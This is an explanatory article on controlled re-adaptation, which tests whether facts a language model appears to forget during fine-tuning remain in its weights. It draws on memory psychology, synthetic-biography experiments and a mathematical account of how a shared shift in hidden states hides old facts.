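# Controlled re-adaptation as a test of whether performance lost in fine-tuning is reversible

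## Lost knowledge and lost access to knowledge

Controlled re-adaptation is a test for neural networks whose performance on some task has fallen. Researchers briefly train the network again on carefully chosen examples and see whether the old performance comes back. If it does, the network probably still had the knowledge it appeared to have lost. The test became prominent with large language models, but psychology had a version of it in the 1880s.

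A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (billions in a current model) that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Knowledge of French verbs or the boiling point of water is stored in weights that also serve many other purposes, and no engineer chooses which weights store it.

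Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised body of text, such as a company's support conversations or a set of recent facts. This training changes the model's existing weights. Developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning.

When a network learns something new, changes to its shared weights can make it do far worse on what it learned before. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting or, in older work, catastrophic interference. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the researchers who first described the effect traced it to the single set of shared weights, which also lets networks generalise to new cases. In that account, new learning "suddenly and completely erased" the old knowledge.

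A drop in score after fine-tuning can mean that a model has lost knowledge or only lost access to it. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about some set of facts, is fine-tuned on other facts, and then correctly answers only 12. Fine-tuning may have destroyed the information. Or the information may still be in the weights, but the questions no longer bring it out because the model now tends to reply in another format or leans towards the answers it has just learned. Either would explain the score of 12. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that accuracy at a single moment of training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. The difference matters in practice because a short refresher may restore hidden knowledge, while erased knowledge has to be taught again. If the goal was to remove the knowledge,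 hidden knowledge is a problem because a refresher may bring it back.

### Available and accessible memory

The same ambiguity arises in people. Someone who can't recall an acquaintance's name may remember it later or recognise it in a list (Koriat, 2000). Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, supplied the terms that psychologists still use. Information is available if it is stored in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under current conditions.

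Their experiment separated the two by changing only the recall test. They played word lists to 929 high-school students in and around Toronto, with each word or group of words following the name of its category (for example, "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon"). Half the students then wrote down what they remembered on blank numbered lines. The other half had sheets that also listed the category names. Both halves had been treated the same until then, so on average they must have had the same material in memory. On a list of 48 words from 48 different categories, the students with category names recalled about 35 words and the students without them about 16. The students without category names therefore had roughly twenty words in memory that they could not recall.

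A category name could help students guess words they have forgotten. A student who has entirely forgotten "cannon" may still write it down because it is a common weapon. Tulving and Pearlstone tested this on the list where cues produced the smallest reliable benefit. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words on that list than students without cues. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated, from published tables of the words people think of when they hear a category name, that guessing would make only about 0.16 of those extra words correct. Students with cues actually wrote down 1.7 more correct words.

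Re-adaptation can restore performance without showing that the knowledge survived fine-tuning, because retraining changes the weights being tested and could in principle teach the model the missing knowledge. This is less of a problem in memory tests that give people a category name as a cue, since the name prompts recall but teaches them little.

### Savings

In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus describes someone who learns a poem by heart, leaves it alone for half a year, and then can recall no more than fragments, however hard they try. Relearning the poem takes noticeably less work than learning it the first time. The reduction in work measures how much of the original learning survived, even though the person could not recite the poem.

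Psychologists call this reduction savings. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, give a small example. Someone needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and, a day later, 20 repetitions to relearn it:

savings = (25 − 20) / 25 = 20%

If relearning takes as long as learning did, savings are zero. If the person still knows the whole list, savings are 100%.

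People also get better at memorising with practice, which the example leaves out. Suppose a fresh list of the same length would now take this person 22 repetitions. Then practice explains three of the five saved repetitions, and the old list only two. Ebbinghaus seems to have seen this, since he adds that the forgotten poem also takes less work than a new poem of the same length. That comparison is an early version of the never-learned control that language-model research needs: a comparable model that never learned the tested material and receives the same retraining. Murre and Dros instead dealt with the practice effect by having their one subject learn lists for three weeks before the main experiment. They also report that psychologists eventually found savings too unreliable compared with other measures of memory and mostly stopped using it, until later versions replaced perfect recall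 with an easier target such as 50% correct.

Neural-network researchers took up the method in the 1980s. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had trained a small network on sums involving 1 (the ones) and then on sums involving 2 (the twos). Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after a second. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, reproduced this drop and then retrained the network on the ones together with the threes, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. This recovery is weak evidence of memory, because the network did about equally well on the threes over the first five passes. Better evidence is that over the first 25 passes it did better on the ones than on the threes, while an untrained network found the two sets equally easy.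 But because the retraining included the tested sums, the network could have learned the answers afresh, so only the speed of relearning is evidence that knowledge survived.

*Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) had already come closer to the modern test. Its network learned 100 random pairings of binary patterns, lost some accuracy while learning five new pairings, and was then retrained on only some of the original hundred. The pairings left out of the retraining also improved, at first almost as much as the retrained ones, and this held even when the retraining set had only ten pairings. Because the pairings were random, the network could not have inferred the other ninety from those ten. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each pairing depends on many weights, so retraining a few pairings pushes all the weights back towards their old values. By their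 formula for a simplified network, retraining half of the hundred initially improves a left-out pairing 94% as much as a retrained one. The benefit to left-out pairings shrinks as retraining continues.

Such improvements need careful interpretation because they can also follow training on unrelated material. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, damaged a similar network and then trained it on unrelated pairings. Performance on the original task rose after the first pass in 63% of 380 runs, though by the sixth pass fewer than half still showed a gain. Their main explanation is again geometric. In a space with very many dimensions, they argue, a move from the damaged weights towards almost any new solution first brings the weights closer to the old one. They also mention Hinton's suggestion that the training may simply make the network's outputs less extreme, which lowers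 the average error without restoring any particular answer. This doubt applies less to a count of correct answers to specific questions than to a fall in average error.

### The inference in premises

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, brought the test to wide notice with an experiment on invented biographies. Their name for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge stored in the weights is spurious forgetting. Two terms help in stating the argument. Recovery data are the examples that researchers use for re-adaptation. Tested items are the questions on which they score recovery, and they keep these out of the recovery data. The argument then runs:

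1. The recovery data neither contain nor imply the tested answers.
2. A model without the knowledge would not reach the same score after the same training.
3. The score returns.

Therefore the knowledge was in the weights before re-adaptation.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. If a model without the knowledge could not have reached the score, and this model reached it, then this model had the knowledge. Premise 1 is the main reason to believe premise 2, and researchers can check premise 1 by inspecting the data, without training a second model. The word "imply" matters because keeping the tested questions out of the recovery data is not always enough. It is enough for arbitrary facts such as the birthdays of invented people, where one person's date cannot be inferred from another's. But a network that sees half of the addition table can work out much of the other half,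 and a high score on the unseen half would then be new learning.

Premise 2 can fail even when premise 1 holds. The recovery data may teach a model how to phrase its answers and which answers are common, and both raise the score of a model without the tested knowledge. If a question has eight equally likely answers, such a model gets it right one time in eight by chance. Zheng and colleagues expect a model without the knowledge to score close to zero on their tested items, which is reasonable when the answers are exact dates and names. For other material the expected score could be much higher, so it is safest to measure it on a never-learned control. The control also has to be fair, because familiarity with the names, the answer words or the question format might speed up learning by itself. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) measures savings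 for single facts in a language model and matches the control on exposure to all three.

The word "returns" in Premise 3 needs a reference point. Re-adaptation may improve an undamaged model too, so the score from before the drop is not quite the right target. A fairer measure is the recovery rate, which is the damaged model's accuracy on the tested items after re-adaptation divided by the undamaged model's accuracy after the same training. If the damaged model reaches 72% and the undamaged one 90%, the recovery rate is 0.8. The argument also works for partial recovery, because any score clearly above that of a never-learned control is evidence that some of the knowledge survived.

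The conclusion is only that the knowledge was still in the weights, in a form that a short training run could make usable again. It does not cover where in the network the knowledge is stored or what had been blocking it.

### Two stronger claims

Zheng and colleagues attribute spurious forgetting to a loss of task alignment, meaning the model's ability to apply knowledge it holds to a given task or question format. (Alignment in this sense is unrelated to whether an AI has good aims.) They write "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", so if the knowledge is intact and performance has dropped, alignment must account for the drop. The plus sign cannot be meant literally, since a model with all of the knowledge and none of the alignment would score about zero, not half marks.

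If a score returns after re-adaptation, some obstacle was removable, but that obstacle need not have been a lost question format. In the models that Palit and colleagues studied, fine-tuning on new facts shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, towards the answers in the new data. This made the old facts unreadable but left their arrangement relative to one another mostly intact. Calling this a loss of task alignment too would stretch the term to cover every reversible loss, and it would no longer explain any of them. Palit and colleagues also found that individual facts in the same models eroded slowly and lastingly as training on new data continued. A drop in score can therefore combine lost access with lost knowledge. To attribute the whole drop to lost task alignment, researchers need a recovery rate close to 1 and independent evidence about the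 mechanism.

A score that stays low after re-adaptation does not by itself prove that the knowledge was destroyed. That conclusion also requires evidence that this particular re-adaptation would have restored the score if the knowledge had still been there, and often nobody has shown this. The run may have been too short, its examples may not have addressed whatever was blocking access, or the retraining may itself have done damage. Tulving and Pearlstone's students missed about 13 of the 48 words even with every category name in front of them. Tulving and Pearlstone allowed that some of the missed words might have decayed in memory, but thought it quite possible that stronger cues would have brought out more.

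## The recovery experiment on synthetic biographies

Ordinary language models are hard to use for this test because they are trained on so much text that nobody can say exactly which facts they learned, or whether the recovery data repeat a tested answer in other words. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by training a randomly initialized network on biographies of invented people. They therefore knew every personal fact the model had been trained on, and at what stage.

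### The invented people and the two tasks

The dataset contains 200,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A program picked the first five at random from fixed lists, and the employer determines the sixth. The first person in the set, Curtis Chase Emley, was born on May 28, 1952, in Elk Grove, California, studied to be a paramedic at Kansas State University, and works for HP in Palo Alto. The program made each draw independently, so neither Emley's name nor anyone else's biography helps predict his birthday.

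Training had three stages:

1. Pretraining. The model read biographies of 100,000 of these people. Each person had five biographies, which gave the same six facts in different orders and wordings. The model went through the whole set dozens of times but saw no questions.
2. Task 0. The model practised answering questions such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" about people whose biographies it had read. This stage was supposed to add no new facts, only the ability to answer questions with the facts already there (task alignment).
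3. Task 1. The model trained on the same six questions about 20,000 new people. It had never read their biographies, so it had to learn each fact from the answer itself.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had designed biographies of this kind to study a different problem, whether a model can learn to answer questions about people it has seen only in biographies. They fine-tuned models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy depended heavily on how varied the biographies were. In a follow-up, Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on five shuffled biographies per person answered more than 96.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for models trained on only one biography per person.

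A model trained on only one biography per person can memorise the text and still be unable to answer questions from it. So if Zheng and colleagues had written a single biography for each person, re-adaptation would probably have failed even on a model that had forgotten nothing, and the low score would have looked like lost knowledge.

### The drop and the recovery

At the end of Task 0, the model's accuracy on Task 0 questions was close to 100%. Zheng and colleagues then started Task 1, and within 150 training steps accuracy on Task 0 fell to about 10%. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples.) With 48 questions in a batch, the model had seen only 7,200 of the 120,000 questions in Task 1, or 6%, so it had barely begun to learn the new facts. Accuracy on Task 0 later rose slowly to about 20%. Palit and colleagues saw a larger rebound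 in a related biography experiment, in which the model partly recovered old facts while it trained only on new ones.

Zheng and colleagues argue that 150 steps are too few to erase knowledge about so many people. This is plausible, but the number of steps means little by itself because the number needed depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. With a learning rate five times smaller, the drop came after about 600 steps, and with one ten times smaller, after about 1,000. These runs do help rule out the possibility that the drop was caused by unstable training at the very start of Task 1.

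The better evidence comes from re-adaptation, which meant fine-tuning each checkpoint on half of the Task 0 data for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and scoring it on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps of Task 1 recovered to nearly 100%, and later ones recovered slightly less, down to 96% at the end of Task 1. The checkpoint from just before Task 1, which can serve as the undamaged model, also scored nearly 100% after the same training, so the recovery rate at the end of Task 1 was about 0.96.

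The re-adaptation was short only by comparison with the other stages. Half of Task 0 is between 150,000 and 300,000 questions, depending on how many people Task 0 covered. At the same batch size, one pass takes 3,125 to 6,250 steps, which is 20 to 40 times as many as the 150 steps that caused the damage. In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues refer to "a small amount of Task 0 data", which fits their ten-example experiment on safety behaviour much better than this one. The size of the recovery set doesn't weaken the case that the facts survived, but it means this experiment shows little about how easily the damage could be undone.

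It is also odd to call the loss one of task alignment, because Task 1 asks the same six questions as Task 0 in the same wording. The model was practising the question format while it was failing on the people from Task 0, so it can't simply have forgotten how to answer questions of this type. The recovery data differ from Task 1 in that they concern people whose biographies the model had read, which probably matters because the model can answer correctly using facts it already has. Task alignment would then have to mean something narrower than a question format, namely the link between a question about a familiar person and the stored fact. Zheng and colleagues look for the change in the model's weights and internal features.

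The pattern persisted when they trained the model on five new tasks in a row, and when each new question asked for two attributes at once. It was faint when each new task covered only 20 people and grew stronger as that number increased. Their explanation is that a model that has already learned facts about 100,000 people can learn about a few more with small changes to its weights.

### Why guessing cannot explain 96%

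A model with no knowledge of the tested people could still guess, using the answers it saw in the recovery data. Because the program drew the values evenly from known lists, it is easy to work out how well guessing would do:

| Attribute | Possible answers | Chance of guessing the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 67,200 (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | 0.0015% |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% |
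| University | 300 | 0.33% |
| Major | 100 | 1% |
| Employer | 263 | 0.38% |
| Employer's city | follows from the employer | depends on the most common city |

The employer's city is the easiest to guess because many companies share a city. In their version of the dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li found that always naming the most common answer worked far better for this attribute than for the others, thanks to New York. But suppose, absurdly, that a model without any knowledge of the tested people got every employer's city right. Its average over the six attributes would still be only about 17%:

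(0.0015 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 1 + 0.38 + 100) / 6 ≈ 17%

The 96% average also limits how unevenly the knowledge could have survived. Each person has one question per attribute, so the six attributes count equally. A model that had lost all knowledge of majors and kept everything else would have scored at most 83.5%. Even with perfect scores on five attributes, the model would need at least 76% on the sixth to average 96%.

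The employer's city adds less evidence than the other five attributes, because a model that retains a person's employer can infer the city from other people at the same company, including people in the recovery data. The other five are independent facts, and the recovery data neither contain nor imply any of them for a tested person.

### How much of the drop was reversible

The recovery rate compares the damaged model with an undamaged one. A related figure is the share of the drop that re-adaptation reversed:

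reversible share = (recovered − dropped) / (original − dropped)

If the original score is 100%, the score after Task 1 is 20% and the recovered score is 96%, the reversible share is (96 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 95%. For the checkpoint at step 150, where the score fell to 10% and recovered to nearly 100%, the reversible share is close to 100%.

These figures are approximate because Zheng and colleagues scored the drop and the recovery differently. They scored recovery by exact match, which counts an answer only if the model produces all of it correctly. For the drop, they used a measure that takes less compute, the probability the model gives to the correct first token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model gives a 60% probability to "Kansas" as the first word of Emley's university, that question contributes 0.6.

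The first-token measure can overstate what a model knows. Of the 300 universities, 115 have names that begin with "University of", so a model that always starts with "University" gets the first token right for 38% of people without knowing anything about them. A birthday starts with the month, which a model can guess correctly one time in twelve. Averaged over six attributes, these two guesses alone give an accuracy of nearly 8%. The score of about 10% at step 150 is therefore not far above what a model could get with no usable personal facts.

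The measure can also understate performance. A model that always gives the correct first token 60% probability scores only 60%, even though it may produce every answer correctly, so the drop could in principle look larger than it was.

Another result in the paper suggests that the mismatch matters little. In a comparison of training methods, Zheng and colleagues report 11.18% accuracy on Task 0 after ordinary training on Task 1. They don't label the measure there, but exact match is the paper's default. With this figure, the reversible share is (96 − 11.18) / (100 − 11.18), or 95.5%. The share hardly changes because the recovered score is only four points below the original, while the drop was 80 or 90 points. The estimate depends more on the original score. If the undamaged model's exact-match accuracy was 98% instead of 100%, the share rises to almost 98%.

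On their slides, Zheng and colleagues describe the old knowledge as "dormant but intact". That fits the checkpoints from the first 150 steps but is slightly too strong by the end of Task 1, where a four-point shortfall on a test of 150,000 to 300,000 questions means 6,000 to 12,000 wrong answers. The score doesn't show how many of those facts had eroded and how many this re-adaptation merely failed to recover.

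### Which knowledge survived

Zheng and colleagues also ran the re-adaptation on checkpoints from pretraining, when the model had not yet seen a question. At that stage there is no performance on Task 0 to recover. The run simply repeats the original test by Allen-Zhu and Li of whether a model can learn to answer questions from what it has read, and the 96.6% in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* suggests that a fully pretrained model would do well on it. (The earliest checkpoints, from before the model had learned the biographies, come close to being never-learned controls.)

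So a model can reach a high recovered score without having been trained on Task 0 at all. The 96% is good evidence that facts about the tested people survived Task 1, but it is no evidence that any of the question-answering ability from Task 0 survived, because the recovery data could have taught that ability from scratch. Measuring savings would be a way to find out. If the model after Task 1 needed fewer recovery questions than the purely pretrained model to reach the same score, then something from Task 0 probably survived.

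It is less clear how the model had learned the tested facts, because Zheng and colleagues describe Task 0 in two ways. In the main text, Task 0 consists of questions about "the same individuals" as pretraining, which would be all 100,000. In an appendix, they write that they used questions about only the first 50,000, and that questions about the others could then show whether the model was using stored facts or learning new ones from the questions. The settings in their published code match the appendix, with fine-tuning on the first 50,000 people and testing on the next 50,000.

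If the re-adaptation used that split too, the model had never practised a question about any tested person and could have learned the tested facts only from the biographies. If Task 0 instead included the tested people, the model had already practised the test questions themselves, five or ten times each, so some of what it retained might be question-and-answer pairs from Task 0 rather than facts from the biographies. The tested facts survived Task 1 in either case, but the experiment is cleaner in the first.

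### The formal definition

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues turn the result into a general definition. Call the original model M_A and the model after fine-tuning on new data M_B. Let L be a model's average loss, a measure of error, on questions about the old knowledge. Forgetting is spurious if two conditions hold:

- Performance has dropped: L(M_B) is much greater than L(M_A).
- Knowledge remains: there is a function f that turns M_B into a new model, M_A′, for which L(M_A′) = L(M_A).

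Taken literally, the second condition excludes nothing, so by this standard no model could ever lose knowledge. The function f could ignore its input and load the backup of M_A, which would restore the old loss exactly. This would work even if every weight in M_B were zero and the network contained no knowledge.

The definition still works because the set-up requires M_A′ to be the result of fine-tuning M_B on another dataset that has no knowledge in common with the old data or the new. This rules out the backup trick, since f is now a training run, and training on questions about other people cannot supply the missing birthdays. The definition therefore depends on the phrase "no knowledge overlap", which Zheng and colleagues don't define formally. Elsewhere they use "knowledge" to mean the connections between a person and that person's six attributes. Two groups of invented people clearly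 share no knowledge in this sense, but it is much harder to say whether two sets of medical questions or programming exercises share any.

Their working test for knowledge causes another problem. They count a model as having acquired a fact if and only if it can use the fact to answer the question. Under a strict reading of this test, a model that scores 10% has lost most of its knowledge, and spurious forgetting is impossible. The test makes sense only if the model is allowed suitable re-adaptation before it answers.

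The definition also requires the old loss to return in full, so the paper's main example, a model that recovers to 96% from an original score of nearly 100%, probably fails it. The reversible share handles such cases better because it allows for partial recovery. The definition doesn't mention task alignment either, so a model can satisfy it regardless of what was blocking access to the knowledge.

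Finally, the definition requires only that some suitable dataset restore performance, and not every suitable dataset will. The later part of Task 1, for example, trains the model on questions about other people and shares no facts with Task 0, and it raised accuracy on Task 0 only from about 10% to 20%. If Zheng and colleagues had used data about more new people for recovery, they might well have concluded that the old facts were gone.

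## How fine-tuning can hide knowledge without erasing it

To find out why the old facts had become unusable, Zheng and colleagues compared how different stages of training changed the weights. Palit and colleagues later built a much smaller model that they could analyse mathematically, then tested their explanation on larger models.

### Early and late updates

The network in the biography experiment is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes this list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to its numbers. The list at any point in the stack is called a hidden state. In this model a hidden state has 768 numbers, so we can picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction in a space with 768 dimensions.

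A change to a layer's weights can push hidden states in some directions but not others. Zheng and colleagues measured the average angle between the directions in which the weight changes from two stages of training could push them. The angle is near 0° if both stages changed the weights in the same space, and near 90° if the two spaces are nearly orthogonal.

Accuracy on Task 0 collapsed during the first 150 steps of Task 1, which changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 training had. Later steps changed them in a clearly different space. The angle between the two spaces was largest in the embeddings and the bottom layers (nearest the input) and much smaller in the top layers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undo the old task alignment and the later steps build a new one elsewhere while storing the new facts.

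The angles alone cannot show that training undid anything, because retracing a path and continuing along it both give an angle of 0°. The angles also depend on how many directions each change uses. A random direction in 768 dimensions makes an angle of about 45° with a 384-dimensional subspace, so a moderate angle can arise by chance. A map of the error on both tasks around the training path is better evidence. It shows that at the start of Task 1, the direction that reduced the error on Task 1 increased the error on Task 0.

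Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that orthogonal updates cause the forgetting, because the score collapses in the first 150 steps, before the near-orthogonal updates occur. Those updates might help explain why the old facts survived another 62,000 steps.

### The linear model and layer freezing

Zheng and colleagues support their account with a simplified network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds the result to that input:

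Xˡ = (Wˡ + I) Xˡ⁻¹

Here X holds the hidden states, l numbers the layers, and I is the identity matrix, which passes the input through unchanged. They assume that the weights are small (size at most δ), that fine-tuning changes them by a small amount ΔW (size at most ε), and that WᵀΔW = 0. The last assumption means that the change pushes hidden states only in directions that the layer's existing weights never use. The layer's old contribution WX and the new contribution ΔWX are then orthogonal:

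(WX)ᵀ(ΔWX) = Xᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0

If the old contribution is (3, 0) and the new one is (0, 4), the sum is (3, 4). The first component is still 3, but later layers now receive a different input and may process it differently.

This is a useful account of how information could survive, but the mathematics doesn't show that it did. The assumption is about how a change relates to the existing weights, but the angles were measured between one change and another. For a whole layer, Zheng and colleagues prove that the shift's overlap with the main direction of the hidden states is at most of order δ + ε. But the shift itself has a length of order ε, so a small change in any direction would satisfy this bound.

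They also show that the total shift in the output of an L-layer network is at most Lε(1 + δ)ᴸ⁻¹ times the size of the input. The bound grows with the number of layers that change, which suggested the remedy of freezing the embeddings and the bottom layers and training only the rest on Task 1.

| Training on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 0 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 40% |
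| Bottom 7 layers frozen, training stopped early | 44% |
| With 20% of the Task 0 data replayed | 77% |
| With 50% of the Task 0 data replayed | 81% |

Accuracy on Task 1 exceeded 99% in every case. Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Freezing worked better than the other methods tested without stored data, the best of which reached 23% at comparable accuracy on Task 1. But re-adaptation after ordinary fine-tuning recovers 96%, so freezing preserves only about two-fifths of the performance that re-adaptation can recover. Training in the upper layers must have hidden the rest.

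Freezing also has a drawback when the new task requires new knowledge. Zheng and colleagues taught ten successive batches of facts to a language model with eight billion weights. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on these facts was 62%. Accuracy was 71% when they froze only the bottom layer after the first batch, but 51% when they froze six layers throughout.

They also tried a more direct remedy, recording the direction of the first 150 steps and blocking movement along it in a new run. Accuracy on Task 0 reached only 13%. The harmful direction varied between runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.4 over ten runs (1 would mean the same direction every time).

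### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues saw old facts return while they trained a Transformer on new ones. The model first learned the biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, the researchers randomly split the possible answers in half and drew A's answers from one half and B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people without replaying any old biographies.

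When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B held up fairly well, but recall of A went through three phases:

- Collapse: recall fell to 12% before the model had learned most of the new facts.
- Recovery: recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
- Erosion: recall then declined slowly and did not come back.

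A second version of the model, which also had the feedforward blocks found in ordinary Transformers, went through the same phases. Recall of A fell to 53% after 30 steps, rose to 93%, and eventually declined to 75%. The new data contained nothing about the people in A, so the facts the model recalled at the 93% peak must have survived the earlier drop.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain this, Palit and colleagues used an associative memory, a small network that stores pairs. Each pair has a key (the subject of the fact) and a value (the answer). The key for fact i is

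kᵢ = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to that fact, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about two people's hometowns, for instance, differ only in the name. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length and uses a second matrix to give every possible answer a score.

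Now train this network on n new facts. For each new fact b, let δ_b be the direction in which moving its hidden state would increase its error fastest. Training changes W₁ so as to move the hidden state the opposite way:

change in W₁ = −(1/n) Σ δ_b k_bᵀ

An old fact a takes no part in this training, and its key stays fixed. But its hidden state is W₁kₐ, so it moves whenever W₁ does:

change in hₐ = −(1/n) Σ (k_b·kₐ) δ_b

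The weight on each new fact's error is the overlap between its key and the old key. The shared parts of the two keys contribute α to the overlap. The random parts contribute very little, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In the 128 dimensions of this model, their typical overlap is about 0.09, and it is positive as often as negative, so most of it cancels over many new facts. This leaves

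change in hₐ ≈ −α × (average of the δ_b)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on a. All the old hidden states therefore move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α.

This movement is large only if the new facts' errors have something in common. Here they do, because the network at first spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers, while every correct new answer is in B's half. Each error therefore includes the same push towards B's half. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel. The old hidden states still move together nearly as far, but the movement no longer favours either half and does little harm.

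The shared push also acts quickly. A new fact's own error enters its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the common part of all the errors enters every hidden state with weight α. With n = 128 new facts and α = 0.5, as in the simulations, the common part has 64 times the weight. The network therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns which answer belongs to which person.

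### A shared shift in numbers

A made-up example shows how such a shift can hide facts. Suppose a model has stored the hometowns of three people. It gives each city a score and answers with the highest-scoring city. Boston, Denver and Miami are in the old half of the answers, and Oslo and Lima are in the new half. Fine-tuning then adds 6 to every score for Oslo and 5 to every score for Lima.

| Person (hometown) | Boston | Denver | Miami | Oslo | Lima | Answer |
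|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (Boston) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 → 7 | 0 → 5 | Boston → Oslo |
| Ben (Denver) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 → 6 | 0 → 5 | Denver → Oslo |
| Cleo (Miami) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 → 7 | 1 → 6 | Miami → Oslo |

Accuracy falls from 100% to zero, yet for each person the correct city still has the highest score among the three old cities. Subtracting 6 from Oslo's score and 5 from Lima's restores all three answers. The correction is the same for everyone, so it contains no information about who lives where.

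Erosion, by contrast, changes each fact separately. If training also lowers Ben's score for Denver from 5 to 2, removing the shift still gives the wrong answer, because Miami now has the highest score, 3. Fixing this requires information about Ben.

In the simulated associative memory, accuracy on A fell to a low of 17%, but even then the correct answer ranked first within A's half for 93% of the old facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight change that acted on the shared direction μ, accuracy returned to 100%.

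### Why normalization withdraws the shift

Transformers typically rescale hidden states to a fixed length, a step called normalization. Because the length is fixed, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. Suppose the fact-specific part has length 1. With no shared part, it makes up the whole hidden state. If the shared part grows to length 2, the total length before rescaling is √5, and the fact-specific part shrinks to 1/√5, or 45%, of the rescaled length.

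Early in fine-tuning, this squeeze helps with the new facts because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers and the squeeze starts to hurt, so training reduces the shared part. Because old and new keys share the direction μ, this correction also moves the old hidden states back.

Palit and colleagues express this in one equation for s, the length of the shared shift:

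ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions and σ is the length of the individual part. The shared margin γ_sh and the individual margin γ_ind are averages over the new facts. γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

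At the start, s is zero and γ_sh is positive because the shared direction leads towards the correct half, so the shift grows. Once s is above zero, −sγ_ind is also positive because γ_ind is still negative, and this speeds up the growth. Soon the network's guesses for the new facts are all in the correct half. The shared direction doesn't help it choose within that half, so γ_sh falls to nearly zero. When the network has learned enough of the individual facts, γ_ind becomes positive, the bracket turns negative and the shift shrinks.

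Without normalization, the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that can reverse the shift. In simulations without normalization, the old facts never recovered. A fuller version of the equation, which tracks each new fact separately, matched the shift in the simulations to within 1% of its range.

The recovery is incomplete partly because the shift shrinks more slowly as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of it can remain. The matrix that scores the answers also keeps a bias towards the new half. Keeping that matrix fixed during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy, but only from 56% to 61%.

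The rest of the loss is mainly erosion, which comes from the small random overlaps between keys that the derivation neglected. These overlaps move each old fact differently, and nothing in the equations reverses the movement. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. Blocking the shared shift throughout fine-tuning prevented the collapse but not the erosion. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on the old facts was 45% with the block and 51% without it.

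### Tests in trained Transformers

The associative memory leaves out most of a language model, so Palit and colleagues returned to their Transformer. They measured how much fine-tuning had changed the score of every possible answer for each person in A. Then, for each attribute, they averaged these changes over everyone in A and subtracted the average from each person's scores.

This correction removed the collapse, leaving only a slow decline. Recall stayed almost perfect where it had previously fallen to 12%. As in the Boston example, the correction cannot have supplied the missing answers, because it subtracts the same numbers for 2,000 people. When they kept only the average change and removed everything specific to a person, recall still collapsed and recovered, but it did not fall as far. The shared shift brings the model close to failing on old facts, and person-specific changes then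 make it fail on many of them.

Across different learning rates and batch sizes, the collapse ended when the model recalled a similar share of the new facts, not after a similar number of steps. Recall of the old facts reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but in every run the model recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model recalled 89% of the new facts before it began to recover the old ones, so this percentage isn't a universal threshold.

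Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe. But the shift fits the original biography experiment poorly. In that experiment, the answers for old and new people came from the same complete lists. When Palit and colleagues used this arrangement, recall declined gradually and was still 94% after 1,000 steps in their Transformer with feedforward blocks, whereas accuracy in the original experiment fell to about 10% within 150. The experiments also differ in the number of new people and in the form of the new data (biographies or questions), so some other shared change may have hidden the facts in the original experiment.

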